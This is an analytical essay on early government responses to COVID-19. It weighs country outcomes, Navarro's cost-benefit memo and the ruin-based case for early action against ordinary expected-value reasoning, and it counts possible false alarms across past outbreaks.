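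Mongolia's first confirmed case, a French visitor, appeared on 10 March. Officials traced the visitor's movements, partly with security cameras, and quarantined about 120 close contacts. Two days later they closed the crossings with Russia to travellers. By 11 June the country had confirmed 194 cases, with no deaths and no known domestic transmission.

Officials detected Mongolia's first domestic transmission on 10 November and traced it to a person who had arrived across the Russian border. Chimeddorj, Mandakh and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Mongolia*, tested the blood of 5,000 people between October and December and found antibodies in 72 (1.4%). They collected all 2,700 rural samples before the first confirmed local case, and 42 were positive. Either the virus had been spreading unnoticed at a low level or the tests gave some false positives. Either way, Mongolia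 had avoided a large outbreak for ten months, and it reported no excess mortality in 2020.

The government then spent much of the winter fighting local outbreaks. It imposed four strict lockdowns between November 2020 and April 2021, totalling 78 days, according to *Patterns of emergency dispatch calls and their changes during the COVID-19 pandemic*. To help the economy recover, it lifted restrictions on 23 February 2021, the day vaccination began. Dorjdagva, Batbaatar and Kauhanen (2022) argue in *Early Lift of Restrictions in Mongolia During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that this was too soon.

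Cases rose steeply after the last of these lockdowns. *Urgent actions to save lives* (Batsukh, Khishigsaikhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that by early June, COVID-19 patients needed more hospital and intensive-care beds than the capital had. Thirty-three severely ill patients had died at home by mid-June. Mongolia had recorded 812 deaths by 1 August and 2,105 by March 2022.

Mongolia's overall gain depends on which deaths one counts. *An approach to assess the impact of measures mitigating burden* (Kozhekenova, Glushkova and colleagues, 2026) compared Mongolia with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, using recorded COVID-19 deaths adjusted for age. Mongolia had the highest rate of the three in 2021. Adding the paper's figures for 2020 and 2021 gives about 92 deaths per 100,000 men in Mongolia, 112 in Kazakhstan and 87 in Kyrgyzstan, which suggests that Mongolia mainly postponed its deaths.

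Mongolia does far better on excess mortality, which is the more reliable measure where many deaths go unrecorded. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists Mongolia as one of only seven countries with fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined. Central Asia averaged 175 excess deaths per 100,000. The delay probably helped because vaccines arrived in time. By 7 July 2021, three weeks after the peak of the first large wave, 55% of Mongolians were fully vaccinated.

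### Taiwan and New Zealand

Taiwan opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, the day before it found its first case. By 23 January it was barring arrivals from some regions. On 27 January it began adding travel histories to health-insurance cards so doctors could see who had been exposed. Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, credit Taiwan's speed largely to its experience with SARS in 2003 and the influenza pandemic of 2009. Taiwan rationed masks, quarantined travellers and traced contacts. It never imposed a national lockdown, and schools and businesses ran almost normally through 2020.

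New Zealand, often mentioned alongside Taiwan, did not act in January. It restricted arrivals from some regions on 2 February, within days of the American ban on travellers from China. The virus entered several times before New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners on 20 March, 20 days after its first detected case. The government then eliminated the virus with a national lockdown and kept it out with compulsory quarantine for arrivals. Cumulative deaths stayed below the expected number until April 2023.

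The United States and New Zealand limited travel at about the same time and had opposite results. Most of the difference came from what New Zealand did from March onward, along with its small population and remote location. Its record is good evidence for elimination, but it also shows that a country could succeed without acting in January.

### When the virus arrived anyway

Elimination protects people only while it lasts, so its value depends on what a government does in that time. Hong Kong recorded 211 deaths from local infections in 2020 and 2021. Omicron then got past the city's controls, and Xin, Law and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* that there were 13,500 excess deaths in 2022, about 90% of them among people aged 65 or over. Relatively few older residents had been vaccinated, although the city had had about a year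 to reach them. Hospitals were so strained that the share of patients who died tripled at the peak.

Taiwan also had its main wave in 2022, as it relaxed its rules. By the end of that year it had recorded 65.8 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, more than South Korea (61.5) or Japan (45.0), according to Hsieh and colleagues. They blame the lack of a clear reopening plan and the vulnerability of older people. Compared with these neighbours, which did not aim for elimination, Taiwan gained an unusually normal 2020 but no lasting advantage in deaths. Its death rate was still about a fifth of Britain's, though the two countries count COVID-19 deaths differently.

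Postponing deaths is a gain even if the totals eventually match. Someone who dies in 2022 instead of 2020 has lived two more years, and many people who caught the virus after vaccination survived an infection that would have killed them before they were vaccinated. Comparisons of final death totals therefore understate the benefit of elimination, although comparisons that stop at the end of 2021 overstate it.

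### Comparing 193 jurisdictions

Boyd and colleagues identified five jurisdictions with an explicit strategy of excluding or eliminating the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Over 2020 and 2021, these five averaged −2.1 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 166.5 in the other 188 jurisdictions.

Most of that gap comes from comparing rich countries with poor ones. The 188 include sub-Saharan Africa, where the average was 312. High-income countries averaged 28 and Western Europe 27, so the gap between similar countries is about 30 per 100,000. That would still be about 18,000 lives in a country of 60 million, but the headline comparison implies more than 100,000.

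The results on borders support the note less than the headline suggests. Boyd and colleagues found no correlation between deaths and how quickly a government banned all foreign arrivals (a coefficient of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Longer bans correlated with lower mortality, but only on islands. This correlation weakened and lost statistical significance when they controlled for government corruption in the 19 islands with data, possibly because well-run governments did many things better. China and Singapore never completely banned foreign arrivals, and relied on quarantine and other measures.

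This is a poor test of acting in January, though, because Boyd and colleagues timed only complete bans. They date Taiwan's to 19 March, New Zealand's to 20 March and Mongolia's to 24 March, so the January measures in Taiwan and Mongolia do not count.

Another problem is that Boyd and colleagues selected the five cases from published studies of elimination, most of which appeared after the early results were known. A government that tried to keep the virus out and failed within weeks would probably not appear on such a list. All five either had dealt with SARS in 2003 or were remote islands, so experience and geography could explain part of their success. Six of the seven countries with fewer deaths than expected were islands, and several of them, including Japan and Iceland, had no elimination strategy.

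Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border restrictions and economic growth, and concluded that strict restrictions may not do significant economic harm. Their data can't settle that, because they define growth as the change in a five-year average, so a 5% loss of output in 2020 would lower the figure by only about one percentage point. Among the richest third of non-island countries, those with longer closures did worse (−0.8%) than those with shorter ones (1.4%), though part of that difference may date from before the pandemic. The safest conclusion is that border closures did not cause an economic collapse large enough to appear in these data.

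### Sweden and the case against restrictions

Sweden is the usual counterexample. In 2020 it relied mainly on recommendations, although it also limited gatherings, banned visits to care homes and moved teaching online for students aged 17 and over. Denmark, Finland and Norway closed schools, kindergartens and many workplaces by law. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) compared excess deaths in the four countries after adjusting for age and sex.

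| Excess deaths per 100,000 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 (−17 to 190) |
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 (−6 to 240) |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 (0 to 242) |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 (59 to 321) |

Sweden did much worse than the other three Nordic countries in 2020 but better afterwards, and its three-year total was in the middle. The ranges overlap too much to rank the four countries with confidence. Some frail people whom restrictions protected in 2020 probably died in 2021 and 2022, and Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2019, which may have left more frail people alive when the virus came. The comparison seriously weakens the claim that compulsory closures saved very large numbers of lives in the Nordic countries. It shows less about timing, since none of the four acted in January and Swedes also reduced their contacts.

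In a January 2022 working paper, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed earlier studies and estimated that the spring 2020 lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by an average of 0.2%. They raised the estimate to 3.2% in a later version. Critics objected that the economists counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, that a single study dominated the first average, and that they excluded epidemiological models. The economists answered that such models assume the effect they are supposed to measure.

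The result from Herby and his co-authors and the English estimates conflict less than they seem to. Herby and his co-authors compared legal orders with milder policies and left out studies of whether an early lockdown works better than a late one. If people cut their contacts voluntarily, a legal order adds little, but the timing of those cuts still matters a great deal. The English models support reducing contacts sooner, but they cannot show that doing so requires a legal order.

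In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee focus more on how governments made decisions. They argue that experts had questioned the evidence for many of these measures in reports written before the pandemic, that officials adopted the measures without seriously weighing the costs, and that universities and the press treated dissenters unfairly. They also report that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower COVID-19 mortality before vaccines arrived. Such comparisons can mislead because states with worse outbreaks had more reason to impose strict rules, but Macedo and Lee's complaint that officials did not seriously weigh the costs is well founded.

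The UK Inquiry, which favoured an earlier lockdown, also found that Britain's four governments had not properly examined what a lockdown would do to vulnerable people or to children kept out of school. Hallett, its chair, writes that the lockdowns "brought ordinary childhood to a halt", delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and deepened inequality. She does not advocate lockdowns and wants governments to act early to avoid them.

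Places that succeeded also suffered such harms. Hong Kong had an estimated 1,800 excess deaths from causes other than COVID-19 in 2020, ten times its deaths from the virus that year, possibly because people put off seeking care. Mongolian schools closed in January, and the government knew of no local transmission when it later extended the closure to the end of June. After March, the government admitted only vulnerable groups through a few crossings, so many Mongolians abroad could not get home. New Zealand's High Court ruled in 2022 that the system for allocating quarantine places had in some cases unjustifiably limited citizens' right to return.

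These examples qualify the argument that early action requires little sacrifice. When the virus is already inside a country, an early lockdown can be short if the government can drive cases down. But measures to keep the virus out have to continue for as long as it circulates elsewhere. New Zealand's near-total ban on foreign arrivals lasted 709 days.

Some critics try to measure the economic damage and health benefits of restrictions in the same units. *RSS Covid*, a set of slides, estimates that the setback to life expectancy in deprived areas after the 2008 financial crisis would amount to 9 to 12 million years of life across Britain's present population. It compares this with about 3 million years that early models suggested restrictions could save. The comparison is doubtful because it assumes that the crisis and the government's response caused the whole setback, and that restrictions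 caused all of the pandemic's economic shock. A severe epidemic would have kept some customers and workers at home even without restrictions. Still, even a small part of that loss would matter, and an official who refused to estimate it could not know whether a restriction was worth keeping.

### Why the early movers acted

The governments that acted first did so before the note appeared. Mongolia's health ministry introduced its first public measures between 6 and 12 January, according to *Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Vietnam*. The country's emergency rules of 24 January were based on a 2017 disaster law, and *The Highly Interrelated Morbidity Respiratory Viruses Cause Among Humans and Animals* attributes the decision to Mongolia's closeness to China. In Taiwan, a health officer monitoring social media noticed the reports from Wuhan, and officials used the command structure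 they had prepared for such an outbreak.

These accounts do not mention Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, and none of them describes a government that acted because it feared human extinction. Bayasgalan and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for Mongolia's decision. Rates of respiratory infection there are always high from October to March, the country had no spare hospital beds, and there was no vaccine.

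## Was the ruin argument needed to recommend early action?

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb told governments not to use cost-benefit analysis on the coronavirus. That instruction would change what governments did only if cost-benefit analysis would have led them to wait. Three days after the date on the note, a White House adviser compared the costs and benefits of a ban on travel from China and concluded that the United States should impose one immediately.

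### The sum in the Navarro memo

Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, sent his memo to the National Security Council on 29 January 2020 with the subject line "Impose Travel Ban on China?" The New York Times published the memo's opening words that April. If the chance of a pandemic was "greater than roughly 1%", Navarro wrote, "the clear dominant strategy is an immediate travel ban on China".

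Navarro offered a choice between "Aggressive Containment" and "No Containment". According to Axios' *Navarro memos warning of mass coronavirus death circulated in January*, he used an estimate from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers that a ban would cost $2.9 billion a month, or $34.6 billion if a pandemic kept it in place for a year. Doing nothing could cost from zero to $5.7 trillion, depending on how deadly the virus was, and in a bad case 543,000 Americans would die.

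We can reconstruct the 1% threshold from these figures. Let *C* be the cost of the ban, *L* the loss from a pandemic, *p* the chance of a pandemic, and *f* the share of the loss that the ban would prevent. On average the ban is worth its cost when *pfL* is greater than *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*fL*)

A ban certain to prevent the whole $5.7 trillion loss pays for itself if the chance of a pandemic is above 0.6%. According to *Trump Trade Advisor's Memos*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, Navarro also gave a lower figure of $3.8 trillion, which raises the threshold to 0.9%. He therefore seems to have reached his "roughly 1%" by assuming that a ban would work completely.

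The table shows how likely a pandemic must be for a year-long ban to be worth its cost if the ban is less effective. The last column uses the cost of a mild influenza pandemic from a September 2019 study by the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's estimates ranged from $413 billion to $3.79 trillion, according to ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness agency.

| Share of the loss prevented | $5.7 trillion pandemic | $3.8 trillion pandemic | $413 billion pandemic |
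|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Half | 1.2% | 1.8% | 17% |
| A tenth | 6% | 9% | 84% |
| A hundredth | 61% | 91% | never |

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on expected value (a loss multiplied by its probability). Navarro did not need the loss to be infinite or irreversible. A loss of $5.7 trillion is a little over a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year, and a country can recover from that. But he was wrong to call the ban "dominant". In game theory a dominant strategy is the best choice whatever happens, and a ban would have wasted money if no pandemic came, which is why Navarro needed a threshold.

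The result depends heavily on how well the ban works. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, argued at the time that such bans only delay the spread, and most of the modelling supports him. It is therefore more reasonable to guess that a ban would prevent a tenth of the loss than all of it, and even a tenth may be too high if the government does little with the extra time.

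But Navarro's calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because a government can lift a ban. Suppose officials knew after one month whether a pandemic was coming. If it wasn't, they could lift the ban, which would have cost $2.9 billion instead of $34.6 billion. A ban that prevented only a tenth of a $5.7 trillion loss would then be worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.5%.

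At a September 2019 briefing on the council's study, a White House official put the historical chance of an influenza pandemic at roughly 4% a year, according to a transcript on the blog The Goldfish Report (2019). That figure is for a year when nobody knows of a dangerous new virus. By 29 January 2020 one was spreading in several Chinese cities and had reached more than a dozen other countries, so a figure well above 4% would have been reasonable. A ban was therefore worth trying under most of the assumptions in the first two columns.

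### Why colleagues discounted it

One senior official who received the memo told Axios that it looked like "an alarmist attempt to bring attention to Peter's anti-China agenda". Navarro and Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, were among the few urging a harder line in January, and both had long distrusted the Chinese government. Other officials told The New York Times that the two men's warnings seem more prescient in hindsight than they were.

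This distrust was understandable. Navarro would probably have welcomed limits on travel from China at almost any level of risk, so his recommendation was weak evidence about the virus. But his motives did not affect the arithmetic, and colleagues who doubted his figures could have substituted their own. The official had a better complaint, that Navarro had presented "an artificially limited range of policy options". Comparing a ban only with doing nothing cannot show whether wider testing or compulsory quarantine for travellers would have prevented more of the loss for the same money.

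Trump restricted entry from China two days later, although it is unclear whether he had seen the memo. On 23 February Navarro wrote again, warning of one to two million American deaths and asking for at least $3 billion for protective equipment, treatments and vaccines. Some staff objected that he gave no basis for the projections. Still, $3 billion is worth spending if it prevents even 1/1,900 of a $5.7 trillion loss. The administration asked Congress for $2.5 billion, and Congress approved $8 billion.

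### Other warnings in January

Most early warnings came from people studying the outbreak, who argued from how fast the virus spread and how many patients it killed. On 23 January a team at the University of Hong Kong reported growing evidence of sustained spread between people. In *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2020), the team estimated that 14% of hospitalised patients would die, with a range of 3.9% to 32%.

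Imai, Cori and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London estimated in *Transmissibility of COVID-19* that each case infected 2.6 others on average. They concluded that, at that rate, control measures had to block well over 60% of transmission. The figure comes from 1 − 1/R0, the reduction needed to bring the reproduction number down to one. They could not say whether China would be able to contain the virus. They had shared an earlier version of the report with WHO and governments between 22 and 24 January.

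The warning most like the note came a day later, on 27 January, when Gabriel Leung, who led the Hong Kong team, called for "substantial, draconian measures limiting population mobility", and wanted them "sooner, rather than later". Medical Xpress' *'Draconian' travel curbs needed to halt spread of virus* (2020) reports that his group used models to estimate that up to 44,000 people had been infected by 25 January, about 33 times WHO's count of confirmed cases for that day. The group expected infections to double every six days. Leung gave much the same advice as Norman and colleagues, and based it on an estimate of the epidemic's size and growth.

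Cirillo and Taleb later argued, in the abstract of their study of historical epidemics, that tail risk "overrides" conclusions drawn from epidemiological models. In January, however, two of the leading modelling groups were already describing an epidemic that only very strong measures could stop, so there was little to override.

On 28 January Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, emailed colleagues urging them to close schools and universities. *Kudlow's Claim About COVID-19 Spread*, an article by FactCheck.org, quotes his reasoning. Mecher did not know what share of infections China was detecting, so he tried three assumptions. If detection was as good as in the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, the new virus spread almost as easily as influenza and had about the same fatality rate as a severe influenza pandemic. If detection was better, the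 virus spread less easily but its fatality rate was in the range of the 1918 pandemic's. If detection was worse, the virus spread more easily than influenza. "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad", he concluded. Norman and colleagues had wanted advice that would hold even if the estimates were wrong. Mecher partly achieved this by checking whether errors in the estimates would change his conclusion.

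The same week, two former officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, published a warning in the Wall Street Journal titled *Act Now to Prevent an American Epidemic*. They said there was still time to avoid a grim outcome, but expected border screening and school closures to "at most buy time".

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, came closer to the note's concern with extremes. Its author put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2%, and thought this high enough to justify preparing. Those figures imply at least a million expected deaths. Explicit probabilities also let people who disagreed say by how much, and bet on it. One reader, who thought the estimates in the discussion far too gloomy, ended up offering ten-to-one odds that deaths in the following year would stay below about 11.6 million.

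### Low risk to whom?

The Council of Economic Advisers had estimated the cost of a pandemic in a 2019 study, four months before the outbreak. Yet in February its acting chairman, Tomas Philipson, told reporters that the virus was not "as big a threat as people make it out to be", according to Business Insider. The study's lead author, the economist Scherbina, later adapted its models to COVID-19 and put the cost of doing nothing at $13 trillion, according to a press report reposted on jimheath.tv. The White House had the tools for a cost-benefit analysis in January, and Navarro was apparently one of the few there who tried to use them.

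Many officials instead reported the risk to an individual at that moment. With five confirmed cases among 330 million people, an American's chance of being one of them was about one in 66 million. Navarro's threshold of a 1% chance of a pandemic and his figure of 543,000 deaths give 5,430 expected deaths, or a chance of dying of about one in 61,000 for the average American. This risk of death is about a thousand times as large as the risk of being a confirmed case.

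Munster and colleagues had drawn this distinction in January, when they wrote that a "low health threat on the individual level" can be a high risk to the population. Nancy Messonnier of the CDC seems to have understood this too. Prevent Epidemics (2020), a public health newsletter, quotes her as saying on 26 January that "we need to be preparing as if this is a pandemic". The next day she told the public that the immediate risk to them was low. Both statements were reasonable, but the public could easily take the second as a reason not to prepare.

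On 25 February, when the United States had 57 reported cases, Larry Kudlow, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the country had contained the virus "pretty close to airtight". In May he defended the remark as a description of the facts at the time and added, "I didn't make a forecast." But a cost-benefit analysis of spending on prevention requires a forecast, so an official who looks only at the current number of cases, as Kudlow did, has not carried out the analysis.

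### Acting on a modest probability

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made a general argument of this kind in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He thought the pandemic had been hard to predict. American share prices reached a record high on 12 February. As late as 20 February, a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the count did pass 200,000 by then.

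Alexander blamed officials and journalists for treating an uncertain pandemic as something they could ignore until somebody proved it was coming. He argued that if experts had put the probability at 10% or 20%, a cost-benefit analysis would have supported quarantines and social distancing. He praised the journalist Kelsey Piper for telling readers on 6 February to prepare for a nightmare pandemic, even though she wrongly wrote that one was unlikely.

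Alexander's readers objected that he had been unfair to experts, as he acknowledged in *Open Thread 152*. Some epidemiologists had been right early, they said, while many of the clever amateurs he praised had not spoken up until late February or March. The January warnings from Hong Kong and London support the claim about epidemiologists.

His argument also depends on probabilities that he mostly had to guess. Suppose a package of domestic restrictions costs 1% of a year's output, or roughly $200 billion. At a 10% chance of a $5.7 trillion pandemic, the package is worth its cost if it would prevent at least 35% of the loss. At 20%, it needs to prevent only 18%. At 3%, the expected loss is $171 billion, so the package is not worth its cost even if it works perfectly. (The superforecasters' 3% was for one month's cases, and they presumably thought an eventual pandemic was more likely.) Expected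 value easily justified travel limits, masks and tests in January. Whether it justified closing schools and offices in countries with a handful of cases depended on the probability of a pandemic, which nobody had agreed on.

### Ioannidis and the demand for better data

The disagreement over numbers became a public argument in March, when governments were imposing lockdowns. On 17 March John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine and epidemiology known for his criticism of weak research, warned of a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". In *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020), he wrote that nobody had reliable evidence of how many people were infected, so governments could not judge how deadly the virus was or whether their measures were working.

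He also worried about the harm lockdowns might do. He argued that even in a very bad epidemic, most of the dead would be people with limited life expectancy, whereas nobody knew what months or years of lockdown would do. He compared locking down without data on the consequences to jumping off a cliff without knowing where one will land. In a passage that MedicalBrief reprinted, he warned that "billions, not just millions, of lives may be eventually at stake".

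Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, answered the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (Lipsitch, 2020). He agreed that the data were poor but rejected what he took to be Ioannidis's conclusion, that drastic action should wait for better data. A week earlier, at a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health press conference (2020), he had explained why missing data could be a reason to hurry. He said that every place in the United States was in one of two situations: "Either we know there are a lot of cases ..." Since infections were multiplying, he thought it safer to assume that the places that had not looked also had many cases. This argument relies on exponential growth and poor testing and does not appeal to ruin.

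Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo did appeal to the ruin argument in their reply. In their July paper, they accused Ioannidis of the "delay fallacy", the belief that we should not decide now because we will know more later. Waiting is also a decision, and often a harmful one while an epidemic is growing. They added that more data would not have helped in the way Ioannidis hoped, since ordinary observations reveal little about a fat tail, and by the time an extreme event provides the missing evidence, it is too late to prevent it. In line with their 2014 principle, they wanted "evidence of no harm" before anyone relaxed.

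They compared the situation to that of a plane passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill and gets off while that is still possible, rather than staying on to gather evidence. In June, Taleb (2020) had written in a shorter version of the reply that any source of uncertainty should push us towards "the most paranoid route". By July the three had added the words "under some conditions". The qualification matters because a country that closes its schools has no alternative as easy as the other flight a passenger can usually take.

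Taleb and colleagues also criticised a comparison that Ioannidis and two co-authors had made between the coronavirus and driving. It found that for people under 65 in 17 of 24 badly hit places, the daily risk of dying from the virus was about the same as from driving 13 to 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues rightly replied that car accidents are not contagious. If a thousand more people than usual die in a short time, the cause is almost certainly an epidemic and not bad driving. Munster and colleagues had made the same point about individual and population risk in January. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can account for contagion by counting the people each patient infects.

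### What fat tails do to the calculation

Their stronger claim is that nobody can estimate the average loss from a pandemic, so Navarro's formula has no trustworthy value for *L*. But a decision to act does not require the full average. If the part of the expected loss that an analyst can estimate already exceeds the cost of prevention, including the rest only strengthens the case for acting. For example, a 2% chance of 50 million deaths contributes a million expected deaths, however much worse the rest of the tail may be.

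Fat tails therefore support early action within an expected-value analysis, as long as the action does limited harm. A travel ban that a government could lift after a month met that condition fairly well. When Ioannidis warned about billions of lives, he was in effect claiming that long lockdowns did not meet it. If he was right, there was a risk of catastrophe with or without a long lockdown, and the ruin argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

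Ordinary analysis can also account for delay. Suppose a ban that starts now would prevent a tenth of a $5.7 trillion loss, while one that starts in a month would prevent a twentieth. By waiting, the government saves $2.9 billion for certain but gives up $285 billion if the pandemic comes. Waiting is worse if the chance of a pandemic is above about 1%, even if the month's delay would settle the question.

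Taleb and colleagues themselves made a cost-benefit argument for early action, and it is probably correct. They wrote that the January note had been "aimed at lowering the economic effect of the pandemic" because "prevention is orders of magnitude cheaper than the cure".

### What the ruin argument adds

The ruin argument still has two practical advantages. First, people can act on it without agreeing on a probability. In Navarro's formula, the probability of a $5.7 trillion pandemic needed to justify action is 0.6% if acting would prevent the whole loss, but 61% if it would prevent only a hundredth of it. Two honest officials could choose different values for the share prevented and reach opposite conclusions, and an official who wanted to avoid a fight with the airlines could choose a value that justified waiting. In January, it was much easier to agree that the virus was contagious, new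 and already crossing borders. A rule based on those facts would also have been harder to dismiss as one adviser's campaign against China.

An analyst can get some of this advantage without invoking ruin by asking how low the probability of a pandemic would have to be for inaction to make sense, rather than asking officials to agree on a probability. Opponents of a one-month trial ban would have had to argue that the chance of a pandemic was below about 0.5%, or that the ban would prevent much less than a tenth of the loss. Few people would have defended the first claim on 29 January, but the second was a serious objection that the ruin argument cannot rebut.

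The other advantage is resistance to delay. People who want to wait can always ask for another week of data, and each request sounds reasonable by itself. A rule that puts the burden of proof on them makes these requests harder to grant. This could have helped in Washington, where the main failure was that people did not do the analysis or did not act on it. But Taiwan and Mongolia avoided delay without such a rule, because their command structures and emergency laws were already in place and officials did not have to win an argument about probability first.

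The ruin argument makes the most difference when a measure is expensive and the chance of catastrophe is small. At a 3% chance of a pandemic, Navarro's method would have ruled out the $200 billion package of domestic restrictions, while Norman and colleagues would have supported drastic cuts in contact without considering the cost. A government that followed them would have been better prepared in 2020 but would also have had to pay for every false alarm. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has criticized such reasoning for leaving out that cost.

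## How often would the same reasoning have raised a false alarm?

To count false alarms, we need a rule specific enough to apply to other outbreaks. The January note sets no threshold, but its argument depends on three conditions: a new pathogen is spreading between people, nobody yet knows how contagious or deadly it is, and people travel enough to carry it around the world. When all three hold, Norman and colleagues call for immediate limits on movement.

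People have travelled that much throughout this century, and doctors know little about almost any new disease in its first weeks. So in practice the rule depends on whether the pathogen is new and spreads from person to person.

### Seven other outbreaks

| Outbreak | Would the rule have fired? | Main response | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Hospitals isolated patients, officials traced contacts, and WHO advised against travel to some cities | Transmission stopped within months, after 774 deaths |
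| H5N1 bird flu, since 2003 | No, because people rarely infect one another | Farmers culled poultry and officials monitored exposed workers | 1,005 known human cases by October 2026, and no pandemic |
| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | Yes | WHO declared a pandemic and rich countries bought vaccines | The virus spread worldwide and killed perhaps 290,000 people |
| MERS, since 2012 | Yes | Hospitals isolated patients and officials traced contacts | Hospital outbreaks ended, but camels still infect people |
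| Ebola, 2014–2016 | Only if an old virus in a new place counts | Some countries closed borders, airlines cut flights, and local teams searched for patients | More than 11,000 deaths, nearly all in three countries |
| Zika, 2015–2016 | No, because mosquitoes do most of the spreading | Governments fought mosquitoes and warned pregnant women against travel | Cases fell, after infections had harmed thousands of unborn babies |
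| Mpox, 2022 | Only if an old virus in a new place counts | Health services vaccinated people at risk, many of whom also changed their behaviour | About 140 deaths in the first year |

SARS is hard to call a false alarm, because it killed about one in ten known patients and might have become a catastrophe if nobody had acted. Bar-Yam (2014), in *Response to CDC Director Frieden's opposition to a travel ban*, attributes stopping it mostly to masks and travel restrictions, while other researchers point out that few patients infected anybody before they had symptoms. On either account, a government that limited travel in March 2003 would have been responding to a real threat.

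H1N1 fits the description much better. Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026), an essay that defends the precautionary principle, reports that WHO projected between two and seven million deaths even if the virus was relatively mild. WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April 2009. Egypt slaughtered its pigs, and Mexico kept spectators out of football matches. The official count reached about 18,000 deaths, and the later estimate of 290,000 that Bar-Yam cites is similar to the toll of an ordinary influenza season. The travel limits required under the rule would have achieved little, since even a 90% cut in travel would have delayed the virus by only about two weeks.

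MERS kills about a third of known patients, and Munster and colleagues note that a single traveller from Saudi Arabia set off 186 cases in South Korea. Nearly all of those infections happened in hospitals, and the outbreak ended in about two months. But camels in the Middle East still carry the virus, so a government that restricted travel from Saudi Arabia in 2012 would have kept its Muslim citizens from going to Mecca and had no obvious date for lifting the restriction.

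So far, the rule has been right not to raise an alarm about H5N1. Herriman (2026), in *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam*, reports a total of 1,005 human cases in 25 countries over more than two decades. American authorities reported five more cases in October and November 2026, one fatal, and found no infections among the patients' close contacts, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). In November, WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) rated the risk to the general population as low. That could change if the virus adapts to people. Norman and colleagues wrote that precaution should cover "current and potential pandemic outbreaks", and if "potential" includes viruses like H5N1, the rule would have been raising an alarm since 2003.

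In these cases, the rule would have been right once, about the coronavirus, and would have raised between two and five false alarms, depending on whether old viruses and SARS count. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, because these are the outbreaks that people remember. Officials also have to decide before they know whether a pathogen spreads between people. The Hospitalist reported that when a new virus called Langya infected people in China, the authorities thought rodents and shrews were the source. Someone who treats uncertainty as a reason to act sooner, as Norman and colleagues recommend, would have had to restrict travel before learning whether the virus spread between people.

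### What the authors said about Ebola, mpox and H5N1

Bar-Yam was worried about Ebola before the West African epidemic. In 2006 he wrote that it might escape the isolated villages where earlier outbreaks had occurred, and he told Motherboard that he had warned WHO in a January 2014 lecture about a coming "transition to extinction". Ebola did escape such villages, and within months it was spreading in large cities.

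His warning about the United States was less accurate. On 15 October 2014, after a traveller from Liberia had fallen ill in Texas, Bar-Yam wrote in *Stopping Ebola globally and in West Africa* (2014) that without a change of approach "the one case in Dallas will turn into ten, then a hundred". Two nurses who had treated the traveller caught the virus, and the Dallas outbreak ended with them. Bar-Yam had made the forecast conditional, and the American government did begin to monitor arrivals from West Africa for 21 days. But he also wrote that nobody expected the current effort to stop the epidemic's growth. By his own later account, cases in Liberia had already been falling for about a month, though they were still rising in Sierra Leone.

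That account, *How community response stopped Ebola* (Bar-Yam, 2016), attributes the decline in Liberia to neighbourhood teams who went door to door checking people for fever. Bar-Yam calls travel restrictions secondary to this screening. In 2014, his New England Complex Systems Institute had supported the airlines that were cancelling flights, in *Ebola outbreak brings our concerns into reality*, while Bar-Yam himself preferred to hold travellers for up to 21 days of observation before they left. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Building Borders around Ebola*, governments' border closures and travel bans stranded refugees and may have complicated the response.

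Taleb wanted travel limits too. In Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb*, he called the epidemic "the place to overreact" if people were ever going to. He argued that infections were multiplying and would be far easier to stop near the source than later. The January note used the same reasoning more than five years later.

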